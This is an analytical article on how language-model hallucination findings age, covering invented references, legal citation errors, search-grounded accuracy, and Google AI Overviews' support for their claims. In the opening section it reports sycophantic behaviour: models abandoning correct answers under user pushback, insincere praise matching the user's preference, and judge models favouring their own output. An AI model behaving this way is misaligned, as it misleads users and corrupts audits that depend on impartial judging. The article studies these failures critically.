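References are a good way to compare models over several years, because anyone can check whether a publication exists. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented references. Some other models still invent them.

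That was one of 50 widely cited findings that Queen and Zou of Stanford University tried to reproduce. They ran each experiment on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to see how much of the original effect remained. They call a finding expired if at most a fifth of the effect is left.

| Outcome by September 2026 | Findings | Examples |
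|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Invented references, miscounted letters, dropping a correct answer when the user objects |
| Weakened | 17 | Hallucinations in niche subjects, invented names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 | |
| Strengthened | 3 | Judge models preferring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

None of the three weaknesses that grew involves stating false facts, although praise that follows the user's preference can be insincere. A model that says it admires a poem because the user seems to like it would judge the same poem differently for a user who seemed to dislike it. Judge models' growing preference for their own output also matters for audits of AI search answers, because many of these audits rely on such judges.

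The list probably makes models look more improved than they are. Queen and Zou chose findings that many researchers had cited, and developers have a strong incentive to fix well-known failures such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Weaknesses that nobody has written about may last longer. Models' weakness on niche subjects, where training text is scarce, has shrunk but not gone away. The verdicts come from a trend across the whole set of models, so a finding can count as expired even if the effect remains strong in a few of them.

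The results still show that a published error rate can quickly go out of date. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) mentions an April 2026 study that compared doctoral students with "generative AI" but had tested only GPT-4o, which was then almost two years old. Someone who quotes the 55% today is describing a model that the leading companies have replaced many times.

Legal citations have improved less. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but later models didn't continue that progress. GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI's figures also show a setback with GPT-5.1,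 though for its Thinking version.

Newer models also wrote more citations per draft and cited less familiar cases, which take longer to check. Drafts averaged about ten citations across the whole experiment, so an error rate of 6.57% means about two wrong citations in every three drafts. This result looks worse than Queen and Zou's, possibly because Liu and colleagues tested free models rather than the strongest ones, and the newest of these came out about a year before Queen and Zou's study. Court citations may also be harder for models to reproduce than citations of scientific papers, because each needs a volume and page number as well as a name.

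Invented references in published research rose sharply after researchers began using language models widely. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimates that at least 146,932 references in papers from 2025 don't exist. This is consistent with the Stanford result, because the total depends on how many people use the models as well as on how often each model makes something up. If ten times as many researchers ask for references and the model invents a fifth as many per request, the number of fakes doubles. Many of the fakes probably also came from cheaper or older models than the ones at the top of a leaderboard.

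## Whether a stronger model makes a search summary more accurate

Webb suggests that AI Overviews may be affected by a problem others have reported in reasoning models, which is that newer ones hallucinate more. The argument that search summaries get worse as models improve has three premises:

1. Stronger models make more false statements when they answer from memory.
2. Models that make more false statements from memory also make more when they have web pages to work from.
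3. Search companies use these stronger models to write their summaries.

The claim about memory holds only for some models and some error rates. Newer models mostly give wrong answers to fewer questions, although several guess more often when they lack the answer. But in the closed-book part of FACTS, Google DeepMind's set of factuality tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave more wrong answers than the models they replaced. We can use these two models to check whether extra errors from memory persist when a model can search.

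### Wrong answers with and without search

In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 alone was wrong 28% of the time, according to the *New York Times* article on Oumi's study. Oumi marked only 9% of the overviews from the Gemini 3 period as wrong. Google told the *Times* that overviews are more accurate than Gemini alone because they draw on the search engine first.

The article doesn't name Google's test, so the two figures may come from different questions. But Kalai and colleagues also got 28% for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA, the source of Oumi's questions, which suggests that different questions aren't the main reason for the gap. Selection probably explains some of the gap, since Oumi could grade an answer only when Google chose to show an overview, while the model alone was tested on every question.

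OpenAI's models show a similar effect on SimpleQA. Search raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 38% to 90%. GPT-5 got 49% right from memory in the test by Kalai and colleagues, and *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5's reasoning version gets 95.1% right with web search. With search, the newer model missed about half as many questions as the older one (5% against 10%), though OpenAI's search tool may also have improved. The test leaves little room for further gains because at least 3% of its questions are faulty.

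*The FACTS Leaderboard* gives a better comparison because every model used the same search engine, Brave. Most of the 1,884 questions in its search test take several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*). The closed-book test has a separate set of 2,104 questions. The wrong-answer shares here are what remains after subtracting right and declined answers, so the closed-book column includes any answers the grader couldn't classify.

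| | Wrong from memory | Wrong with search | Right with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 23.5% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.2% | 11.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 31.0% | 13.2% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.5% | 24.6% | 62.4% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36.9% | 8.1% | 65.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 55.5% | 9.9% | 73.2% |

In all three pairs, the share of wrong answers moved in the same direction with and without search, which gives some support to the idea that errors carry over, though how much they do varies a lot. GPT-5.1's share of wrong answers was 14 points higher than GPT-5's from memory and 11 points higher with search. Claude 4.5 Opus's share was 19 points higher than its predecessor's from memory but only 2 points higher with search, and its share of correct answers was also 8 points higher.

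Across companies, how often a model is wrong from memory doesn't reliably predict how often it is wrong with search. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest error rate in the table when it answered from memory, but the second-lowest with search, after Claude 4.1 Opus. Both Claude models declined many questions even after searching (17% and 27%), which reduced their wrong answers.

Gemini 3 Pro gave half as many wrong answers as Gemini 2.5 Pro. That may overstate the progress, because Google's researchers had used earlier Gemini models to filter out easy questions, and a test built from questions that older models get wrong tends to favor a newer one. Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4% of the questions, down from 12.6%. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 73% of the time, up from 65% (the conditional hallucination rate). A user who asks something that the search can't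 answer is therefore slightly more likely to get a wrong answer from the newer model, but there are far fewer such questions.

### Unsupported claims with and without search

Search is less effective at making claims match their sources. Fan and colleagues tested this with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model generated two follow-up questions in place of a user, and the model under test had to cite a source for each factual claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it, even if the claim was true. For programming, they instead counted responses with at least one invented package, function or similar error.

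They ran two models both with and without web search:

| Hallucination rate, without → with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Claude had the higher error rate from memory but the lower one with search, so this is another case where ranking the models by their errors from memory would give the wrong order for search. GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions and Claude's on coding were slightly higher with search than without it.

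In most of the remaining errors, the source was real but didn't support the claim. On the research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of claims that the cited source failed to support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. In one example from the study, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change.

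Fan and colleagues think one reason is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are easiest to get as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, which may explain much of why GPT-5.2 did worse.

These rates are much too high to apply to ordinary searches because Fan and colleagues chose difficult subjects, and half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The judge model also made mistakes. In a sample of just over 120 claims, it agreed with people 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The study has no results for Gemini with search because the judge couldn't open the links that Google's tool returned.

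### Which model writes an overview

Google has usually kept its strongest model for a minority of searches. Before January 2026, it sent simple questions to faster, lighter models and used more powerful ones only for complex questions, according to Chrome Unboxed.

Google added Gemini 3 to Search in stages. In November, Reid (2025) announced in *Google Search with Gemini 3* that it would come to AI Mode first. Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally* (2026) reports that in January Google began using the larger Gemini 3 Pro for some complex overview questions, but only in English and for paying subscribers. About a week later, Google announced in *Just ask anything* that "Gemini 3" was now the default for overviews worldwide, without naming a version. According to The Decoder, it was probably Flash, which is faster and less capable than Pro.

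In May 2026, Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was the new default in AI Mode. According to Southern, Google has also used Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest overview questions since November. The models in overviews are customized for search, so even a benchmark score for the right version of Gemini was measured on a slightly different model.

A change in the Pro model, for better or worse, has no effect on an overview that a Flash model writes. The Decoder notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro's conditional hallucination rate was 38 points lower than the earlier Gemini 3's, but that improvement does not make Flash-written overviews more reliable. Likewise, if a future flagship model guesses more than its predecessor, most people searching for a recipe or a bus timetable may never see anything it wrote.

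### Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 on the same 158 questions

The most direct evidence comes from grading overviews before and after Google changed the model. Oumi had 158 SimpleQA questions for which it could assess an overview in both October 2025 and February 2026. Webb gives these results:

| | October 2025, Gemini 2 | February 2026, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the cited passages support every claim | 52% | 38% |
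| Right, but at least one claim is unsupported | 37% | 56% |
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |

The share of answers that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The share that were correct but not fully supported therefore rose from 37% to 56%. The *Times* and The Decoder describe the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's breakdown they are shares of all 158 overviews. As shares of the correct answers, they would be 42% and 60%.

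With only 158 questions, chance could have moved these figures quite a bit. If we treat the two rounds as independent samples, the 95% interval for a change from p₁ to p₂ is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 158]

The estimated change in the share of right answers is 5 ± 6 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a 1-point loss to an 11-point gain. For answers that were both right and fully supported, the estimate is −14 ± 11 points, a fall of between 3 and 25. The gain in accuracy could be due to chance, but the loss of support probably isn't.

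Both rounds used the same questions, so they weren't really independent, and a paired comparison could give a firmer answer. The number of wrong overviews fell from about 17 to about 9. If the newer overviews corrected eight of those 17 and made no new mistakes, the result is like eight coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens less than 1% of the time. If they corrected all 17 but got nine other questions wrong, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Webb doesn't say how many answers went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

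The full rounds give stronger evidence that accuracy improved. It rose 6 points, from 85% in October to 91% in February. The February round had 1,609 overviews, and the October round must have included at least the 158 that appear in both. Even if October had only those 158, the margin of error on the difference would be ±5.7 points, and with 500 it would be ±3.4. But the two rounds contained different sets of questions, so an easier mix in February could account for some of the gain.

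Neither result isolates the effect of the model. Between October and February, web pages changed, and Google may have adjusted its ranking, the rules for when an overview appears, or the way it chooses links. Some of the October overviews probably came from a lighter model than Oumi's labels suggest. The comparison is therefore between Google's whole product at two dates. It still counts against the conclusion that overviews give more wrong answers with each upgrade, since the best estimate is that wrong answers fell by almost half.

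The fall in support may also depend on Oumi's strict rule about which text counts as evidence. Xu and colleagues used a looser rule and found that only 11% of claims were unsupported in overviews they collected after the switch to Gemini 3. Nobody ran the same audit on the Gemini 2 overviews, so it is unknown whether support would also have fallen under the looser rule.

### Why support could fall while accuracy rose

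Accuracy and support don't have to rise and fall together, and they were almost unrelated in the audit of health overviews. Still, a 14-point fall in a few months needs an explanation, and several are possible.

One possible explanation is that the newer overviews were longer, and so had more chances to include an unsupported claim. The share of correct overviews that were fully supported fell from 58% (52 of 89) in October to 40% (38 of 94) in February. If claims are unsupported independently and at the same rate in both rounds, length alone would explain the drop if the February overviews had about 70% more claims each (ln 0.40 / ln 0.58 ≈ 1.7). The February overviews averaged about three claims, so the October ones would have needed to average about 1.8.

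A stronger model may make more claims when it answers trivia questions, but Webb gives no claim count for October. HalluHard has some indirect evidence from models working without search. When Fan and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high on legal questions, the number of different references it cited rose from 734 to 1,073, while its hallucination rate stayed at about 45%. A model that reasons for longer can write more without becoming less reliable per claim, and more of its answers will then contain at least one bad claim. Oumi could test this explanation by counting the claims in the overviews it saved.

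Another possible explanation is that Gemini 3 adds more from memory. The best evidence is a part of the FACTS benchmark that requires the model to answer only from a document it is given. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, a fall of about 5 points with a margin of error of 3 points. Both models had the same documents, so changes to the web can't be the cause. Over the same upgrade, accuracy on the closed-book test rose from 63% to 76%. A model that can recall more facts has more to add, and its additions are more often true, which would produce the results Oumi saw.

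I would not rely too heavily on this comparison, because the FACTS results are for the Pro models and most overviews probably came from Flash. The test also includes an instruction not to use outside knowledge. Fan and colleagues argue that tests of this kind partly measure whether a model follows instructions. Google may not give its overview model the same instruction.

It also isn't a general rule that stronger models stray further from their sources. In the same tests, several other upgrades improved both scores:

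| | Right with search | Answers that stick to the supplied document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 63.9% → 83.8% | 74.2% → 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 64.6% → 77.7% | 45.6% → 69.6% |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 77.7% → 62.4% | 69.6% → 50.0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus → Claude 4.5 Opus | 65.0% → 73.2% | 54.8% → 62.1% |

Only the Gemini upgrade made answers more accurate but less well supported. GPT-5.1 was worse on both measures. The other two upgrades were better on both, so a developer can evidently improve accuracy without weakening support.

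The third possible explanation is that Google attaches some links after the model has written the text. Experiments on other systems show that this can happen, but nobody outside Google has tested it on overviews. As Webb points out, Gemini may also receive pages that the overview never links to, so a claim that appears to come from the model's memory could come from one of those pages.

Late linking would explain why support is low, but it would explain why support fell between October and February only if Google did it more often or less well in February. Even if Gemini 3 had written the same sentences as Gemini 2, support would have fallen if Google had started linking to shorter passages, because Oumi's judge would have had less text to check each claim against.
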